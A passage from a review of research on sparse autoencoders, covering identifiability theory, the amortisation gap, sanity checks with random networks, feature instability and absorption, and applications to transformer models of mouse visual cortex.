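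Real autoencoders never reconstruct activity perfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) allows for this error and proves that two training runs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if four conditions hold: reconstruction error is low, the dictionary roughly preserves lengths for the combinations that occur, feature strengths vary enough, and no two features always occur together. The agreement becomes exact as the error approaches zero. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, the error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for inputs of length 1, so the theorem guarantees little for that model. The theorem also covers only agreement between runs, which can both learn the same wrong features.

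### A framework for brains and artificial networks

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine results of this kind into an account of both biological and artificial networks:

1. A network trained to classify its inputs recovers the underlying features of the data up to a linear map.
2. Sparse coding separates the features that the map has mixed.
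3. Tests of interpretability show whether the separation worked.

The claim about linear maps rests on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024). If the data come from clusters of features on a sphere, and the network reaches the lowest possible classification loss, then the network's activity is a linear function of the features. In an earlier version of the paper, Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision network. The sum of its activity for a picture of an elephant and its activity for a picture of a pink ball is close to its activity for a picture of both. Across ten examples, this additivity was statistically significant in the network's activity but not in the raw pixels.

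The theorem has a serious gap, which they acknowledge. It assumes as many dimensions as features, whereas sparse coding is needed only because there are more features than dimensions. It also assumes dense features, but the separation step requires sparse ones. Features also cannot combine by simple addition alone, because adding up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle.

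The separation step relies on compressed sensing, so it needs only a few features to be active at once and a mixing matrix that maps different sparse codes to distinguishable activity. Researchers cannot check these conditions directly without knowing the true features. Nelson and colleagues can measure how well a learned dictionary preserves vector lengths, but that dictionary may not match the true features.

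If the assumptions hold, sparse coding could also explain how brain regions communicate. Hillar and Sommer point out that only a small share of the neurons in one region send fibres to another, so the receiving region gets a compressed signal. The receiving region could recover the original sparse activity by learning a sparse code for that signal, without knowing how the fibres mixed it.

The last step measures interpretability because the true features are unknown. In one test, people see a list such as "one, two, three, elephant" and pick the word that does not belong. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which precision on such a test rose from 46% for ordinary word vectors to 92% for sparse ones. These scores depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out could be "android", because the others are fruits, or "orange", if the others are read as technology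 names.

Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is always more interpretable than a mixture of features, so they treat a high score as a sign of success. The assumption is plausible for a mixture of elephants and balls, but less so for salt and pepper. A person would easily understand a dictionary element for "salt and pepper", so the score could be high even though the dictionary is wrong.

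### The amortisation gap

Most of these guarantees concern the best sparse code for an input, which usually takes an iterative search to find. A sparse autoencoder computes its code in a single pass, and the difference between the two codes is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap cannot be zero if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once.

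To see why, suppose the features are activated one at a time at strength 1. The inputs to the latents' ReLUs form a table with *N* rows and *N* columns. The diagonal entries must be 1, and the others must be zero or negative so that the wrong latents output zero. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the inputs to the ReLU add up, so latent 1 receives 1 plus feature 2's effect on it. The total must still be 1, so that effect must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so the table must have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means it has *N* independent rows. But all the information passed through only *M* dimensions, so the table can have at most *M* independent rows. This version leaves out biases, but O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem extends to encoders that have them.

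The theorem concerns exact strengths for every possible combination, so an encoder that doesn't meet this standard can still be useful. In the three-feature example, a single pass finds the right two features when both are equally strong, but halves their strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that full recovery is possible in the limit where almost every input has only one active feature, if the overlaps between features are zero or negative.

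O'Neill and colleagues compared iterative sparse coding with autoencoders on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the average correlation with the true features was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the autoencoder. When the encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a wide extra layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. The smaller test was hard for any method because, with the constant of 2 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found, recovering three active features out of 16 would take about ten dimensions, and the test had only eight.

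Nelson and colleagues measured how much the gap affects agreement between training runs. The table gives the number of latents that two runs both activate for the same input, divided by the number that at least one of them activates. All the autoencoders had 4,096 latents and 768-dimensional inputs.

| Method | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k encoder | 0.11 | 0.40 |
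| One-pass encoder that allows negative activity | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Same dictionaries, with a separate search for each input | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Five-step encoder, with a penalty on poorly conditioned dictionaries | 1.00 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the separate search nearly doubled the agreement without changing the dictionaries, so the one-pass encoder was clearly limiting agreement. On the language model, the search made agreement worse. The five-step encoder also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia-160M but the least consistent latents. Better inference therefore did not make features more stable in language models, where stability matters most, perhaps because the dictionaries were not good enough or the activity does not fit the linear model.

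Barin-Pacela and colleagues also conclude that the dictionary is the larger problem. In their simulations, iterative search recovered the features almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but with an autoencoder's dictionary it did not do meaningfully better than the autoencoder's own encoder. More training data did not close the gap. They also tested combinations of features missing from the training data, where a fixed encoder is at a disadvantage because it has adapted to the combinations it was trained on.

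Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger encoders might extract features that the language model itself cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues' results on GPT-2 suggest that stronger encoders may not make features harder to understand. The median automated interpretability score was 0.83 for an encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for a standard autoencoder. But iterative sparse coding also scored about 0.6, so a more thorough search does not by itself make features clearer. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they tuned iterative sparse coding poorly.

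### Why a unique feature need not make sense

These theorems do not require features to mean anything, so they apply equally well to artificial data made from random vectors. Hillar and Sommer describe an example with real images, in which researchers compressed patches of natural photographs with a random matrix and then learned a sparse dictionary. The dictionary's vectors looked like noise, but the codes were still correct, and comparing them with the original patches revealed the familiar edge filters. Someone with only the compressed data could have learned the correct dictionary without being able to see what it represented.

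Peng and colleagues suggest a reason why people can nevertheless understand many features of language models. Anyone who must describe many situations with a few words for each is under pressure to choose reusable words. A word for "tree beside a pavement" is less useful than separate words for "tree" and "pavement", because trees and pavements also appear without each other. Human languages share many basic concepts, such as "river", "red" and "to drink", and language models may be under similar pressure.

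This hypothesis does not follow from the uniqueness theorem, which compares different descriptions of one network's activity. The theorem would imply that the features recovered from people and a language model match only if both already built their representations from the same features. Even the two embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied had only about 11,000 closely matching features in dictionaries of 131,072.

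## Whether sparsity explains why the recovered features are interpretable

Bricken argues that people can understand the latents of a sparse autoencoder because they correspond to things in the world. Only a few objects or concepts matter at any moment, so a network can store many of them in superposition with little interference. Of the many ways to describe the network's activity as a sum of vectors, the one that uses few vectors at a time should be close to the network's own, and a sparsity constraint finds it.

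This argument makes three claims: that people can understand the latents, that the latents match variables the network uses, and that sparsity is the reason for both. Each claim needs its own evidence, as the salt-and-pepper example showed. Much of the research since 2023 has been about whether the usual evidence that latents are understandable also shows that they match variables the network uses.

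### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any interpretable latents that an autoencoder finds in it cannot come from training. Bricken and co-authors shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activity. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others, which the researchers could not interpret, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training gives a network's activity a richer structure than the text alone provides.

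This contrast is harder to see in larger models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with copies whose weights had been randomised. Another language model explained each sampled latent, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated it. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomised networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken's result. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

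That control suggests where the high scores come from. In a random network, every occurrence of "nature" still starts from the same vector, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it and a language model can describe that latent correctly. Text is already sparse, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose an input is *y* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of *D* are feature vectors. Multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

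$$Wy = (WD)\,z$$

The features change direction but keep the same strengths. In small experiments, the nonlinear steps of a random network seemed to make activity even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on transformers.

Part of Bricken's argument still holds after this test, since sparse structure in the data does make understandable latents recoverable. But an understandable latent may reveal only what is in the text. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders learn more from trained networks than from randomised ones. They also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the interpretability scores did not capture. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later latents represent more abstract properties. In randomised networks, most latents kept responding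 to one token or a few.

Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Rare tokens in text often carry a specific meaning, whereas chess moves need not correspond as closely to useful concepts, such as a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Games may therefore be a better test than text of whether an autoencoder recovers what a network has learned.

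The best reply to the random-network results is the causal evidence that changing the Arabic latent's activity changed the model's predictions as the latent's description implied. Structure in the text cannot by itself explain such effects.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the dictionary vectors were frozen at random values, and in another, the encoder was. In a third, the dictionary vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

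They also ran a stricter version of the causal test. In a statement such as "Paris is in France", they replaced some of the latent activity for "Paris" with that for "Tokyo". A perfect edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The next table compares fully trained autoencoders with the partly random ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
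|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results weaken the causal reply, because an autoencoder can support precise edits without having learned its dictionary freely. However, the constrained dictionary in the third version could still learn a great deal. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows each vector to turn by 37 degrees. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random vectors to any given feature would have a similarity of about 0.09 with it. Turning that vector 37 degrees towards the feature would raise the similarity to about 0.67, whereas two unrelated vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

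The versions with completely frozen parts are a cleaner test, and they did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on editing. They came much closer to fully trained autoencoders at detecting concepts, where one with a frozen dictionary scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one with equal sparsity. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

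They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The test was severe, because by the rule from compressed sensing, with a constant of 2, recovering the strengths of 20 active features would take about 200 dimensions. But the top-k result shows that the data contained enough information to find the feature vectors, even though the other methods did not find them.

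When the features' frequencies varied widely, as they do in language models, the top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of them and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

### Features that change from one training run to the next

If latents match a network's own variables, two autoencoders trained on the same network should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. They conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

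Top-k autoencoders recovered the most features from artificial data, but on real models they were less consistent than ReLU autoencoders with an activity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Real activity may not fit the assumption that features are independent and that a similar number are active each time.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the most substantial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

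They also found that different runs may divide the same small region of the activity space in different ways. For example, suppose a network uses every direction in a plane equally often. One run might produce axes at 0 and 90 degrees, and another at 45 and 135. The closest vectors from the two runs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so a strict comparison would count them as different features, although both pairs of axes span the same plane. In such cases the network's real variable may be the plane rather than any single latent.

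This defence saves much of the method's practical value but gives up the idea that every latent is a separate variable in the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without reproducing the same features.

### When the sparsity constraint distorts features

The right amount of sparsity helps when the data fit the theory. On artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders with enough latents recovered the true features almost perfectly within an intermediate range of sparsity penalties. Recovery was worse outside that range, and too strong a penalty favours codes that are sparser than the true ones.

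Hierarchical features illustrate this. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "spaniel" with perpendicular vectors, and a text about a spaniel activates both equally. As with "the" in physics text, the penalty favours a single latent whose vector points halfway between the two. The dog latent can then stay inactive, so it seems to represent "dog" but does not activate on text about spaniels.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2025). In language models, they found latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a particular letter but missed some of them. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not respond to "short", because a latent for that word has absorbed the information about its first letter. Changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder did not solve the problem.

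Other latents can fill such gaps, as with the Arabic latent that Bricken and co-authors studied, so the information remains in the code as a whole. But anyone who uses a single latent to find every text about dogs, for example, would miss some without warning. The nested autoencoders described earlier are one attempt to reduce this problem.

The penalty may also be responsible for some of the many latents for "the" in different contexts, but Bricken and co-authors think that others correspond to variables the model itself uses. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately and added their effects, it could favour words that follow "the" and words that occur in physics, but it could not give extra weight to words that are likely only when both conditions hold. A separate variable for "the" in physics would allow sharper predictions. Researchers could test this explanation by checking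 whether such a latent affects predictions in a way that the two separate features together do not.

Some features are not sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents that respond to a large share of tokens, which many researchers had considered training artefacts. When they removed the directions of these latents from the network's activity and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, few new dense latents appeared. They should have reappeared if the training method produced them regardless of the data. Some of the dense latents tracked position within a text, and others were related to parts of speech or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

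Dense latents support the claim that autoencoders find variables the network uses, but they contradict the premise that only a few things matter at a time. For example, a model may need to track its position in the text at every token. The premise fits topics and objects better than it fits the variables a network needs to process any text.

### Finding known concepts and discovering new ones

If autoencoders isolate the right variables, their latents should be useful for detecting or changing a concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two large comparisons that found they were not. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder latents did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activity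 directly.

Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, detected them better than a sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and finetuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

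Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that an autoencoder reconstructs the activity imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the original, and a classifier trained on them can be expected to do worse than one trained on the activity itself. This does not fully answer Kantamneni and colleagues, who also tested scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. If one latent captured a concept cleanly, a classifier should need fewer examples to find it than to learn a direction from scratch. The latents gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

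The main defence of autoencoders is that these tests all start with a concept the researcher already knows. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. For example, a researcher could ask which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them, then read the descriptions of the most predictive latents. A classifier trained to detect one chosen concept cannot produce a list of candidate properties.

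Usefulness for discovery is a good reason to keep using autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses their latents as variables. A latent that describes headlines about protest can suggest a hypothesis about readers even if the language model never uses that latent's direction. Latents used for discovery only have to be understandable and predict something, which is a lower standard than the one in Bricken's argument.

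Searching through many latents also produces false discoveries. Out of 32,000 latents with no real link to a property, about 1,600 would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with artificial copies of latents called knockoffs. The copies imitate the correlations among the real latents but contain no additional information about the property. If a real latent helps a classifier much more than its copy does, its link to the property is unlikely to be due to chance.

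Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active latents of a small language model and to 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It selected 129 latents as related to whether a review was positive, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, but a latent that tracks something else, such as Arabic script, should also fail a test of sentiment. The false-discovery guarantee assumes that a normal distribution describes the latents well enough, which is doubtful for latents that are exactly zero on most inputs.

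The selected latents were also not especially sparse. Seven of the ten with the strongest evidence were active on more than half the inputs. Choosing the most active latents beforehand made this result more likely, but the result is still another sign that useful latents can be dense.

### How scoring and encoder design affect what looks interpretable

Sparse latents can get high automated scores because they rarely activate. Korznikov and colleagues used a common design that tests each description on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. Suppose a latent activates on 0.2% of passages, all about quantum physics, and its description is "science", which fits 2% of passages. The description fits all 50 activating passages and only about one of the 50 random ones, so it scores 99%. Yet in ordinary text, nine out of ten passages that fit the description would not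 activate the latent.

A harder test would include near misses, such as passages about chemistry. Without them, a high score shows that a latent responds to a narrow range of text, but not that the description has identified the right range. This may help explain why about 30% of the latents from even a completely random encoder scored above 0.7. A latent that responds only to the most extreme 0.2% of activity along any direction may well respond to similar tokens, because similar tokens have similar vectors.

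Human ratings avoid some of these problems, and in Bricken and co-authors' test latents scored much higher than neurons. Some latents, however, matched their descriptions only in about the top 60% of their activation range. Bricken and co-authors point out that strong activations have the largest effect on the model's output, so errors at low levels matter less. But most activations are weak, so a description that fits only the strong ones does not explain most of the latent's activations.

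The encoder also limits which features can appear. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a boundary and zero on the other. If a network arranged small, medium and large objects along a line at 1, 2 and 3, one latent could respond only to large objects and another only to small ones, but no single latent could respond only to medium ones. An analyst who found no latent for medium size might conclude that the network has no such variable, when the latent is missing because of the encoder's design.

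Hindupur and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Projecting Assumptions* by showing that each type of autoencoder assumes a particular geometry. It can miss concepts that do not fit that geometry, such as those that need several dimensions or that a flat boundary cannot separate. They designed an encoder that compares distances and uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give weights of zero, and it found concepts that other types missed. Because it activates units according to distance, as sparse distributed memory does, its activation rule is closer to that model's than a ReLU encoder's is.

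Different sparse methods therefore need not converge on one set of features. Autoencoder developers reply that researchers can choose an encoder to suit the data, as with any other statistical model. That is reasonable, but it means that the recovered features depend on the geometric assumptions built into the encoder as well as on sparsity.

### Few connections instead of few active units

Sparse autoencoders leave the language model unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers while forcing most weights to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it.

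The remaining circuits were small enough to follow by hand. In the quotation task, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then copied the type of the opening mark to the end of the quotation. Removing these parts destroyed the model's ability to do the task. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with similar prediction loss.

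Limiting connections discourages superposition in a way that limiting activity does not. If a network spreads a feature over 27 neurons, as Bricken's model did with Arabic, it needs connections to and from all of them, far more than if it stored the feature in one neuron. Bricken and co-authors did not limit connections in their models with sparsely active neurons, and individual neurons still mixed unrelated features. The OpenAI result therefore suggests that the 2023 conclusion against changing the architecture was too pessimistic, at least for small models and simple tasks.

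Gao and colleagues' models also had mildly limited activity, with about a quarter of units active, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of sparse weights. At a given size, sparser weights made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If having few connections matters more than having few active units for making neurons understandable, then activation sparsity is not the general explanation of interpretability that Bricken proposes.

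### The same methods on brain recordings

Bricken expects sparse autoencoders to work on brain data too, because brains may also store more features than they have neurons. Many neurons in the brain respond to several unrelated things, like polysemantic units in a language model. If the same method separated these neurons' signals into understandable features, that would connect brains and artificial networks more directly than a resemblance between their circuits.

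In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) developed an automatic measure of how understandable a visual unit is and checked it against a large set of human judgments. In artificial vision networks, they found directions in the activity that were easier to understand than single neurons. Their conclusions largely held for three datasets of visual responses recorded in the brain. They suggest that the brain may use superposition, although combining several noisy neurons could also produce a clearer signal without it.

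Two years later, in *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging of brain activity in the visual cortex of 256 mice. They added a top-k autoencoder with 192 latents near the model's output, where each activity vector has 64 dimensions. They analyzed recordings made in V1 while the mice watched striped patterns that moved in one of eight directions at one of five speeds.

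The original transformer identified the direction or the speed correctly about 45% of the time, and the version with the autoencoder stayed above 40%. Guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed. The latents were also more selective. The median latent responded to 40% of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for the transformer's own units. Some latents corresponded to the genetic type of the recorded neurons, which the model had not been trained to predict. Removing the latents associated with a variable made the model worse at processing it.

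This shows that an autoencoder can make a model of brain activity easier to inspect, but it is weak evidence about the brain's code. The transformer had learned to predict the stripes, so its last layers should represent direction and speed regardless of how the cortex represents them. The researchers also mapped what each latent responds to using the transformer's predictions instead of the actual stimuli, so the maps show which latents accompany which predictions. More than half of those predictions were wrong. A latent that responds to 16 of 40 combinations is also far from representing a single feature.

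A more convincing test would train the autoencoder directly on recordings from many neurons. People should find the latents easier to understand than single neurons when they judge both without knowing which are which, using examples that include near misses. The latents should also reappear across training runs, samples of neurons and, where the features are general enough, animals. Such a test needs a large and varied set of stimuli. The 2,250 photographs that Tang and colleagues showed to macaques would probably contain too few examples of most features.

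The controls from language models also apply here. An autoencoder trained on the images, or on a random network's responses to them, would show how much structure comes from the world and how much the brain adds. To test whether sparsity is responsible, researchers would have to vary the sparsity constraint while keeping the number of latents and the rest of the method the same. If a denser code produced latents that were just as understandable and stable, sparsity would not be the explanation.

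The strongest evidence would come from changing the brain's activity. Researchers can use light to make chosen neurons fire, so they could activate a group in the proportions that a latent's dictionary vector specifies. If the latent represents leftward motion, an animal trained to report motion should then report leftward motion more often. Stimulating the same neurons equally strongly but in different proportions should have less effect. Together, these results would show that the brain uses the direction the autoencoder found.
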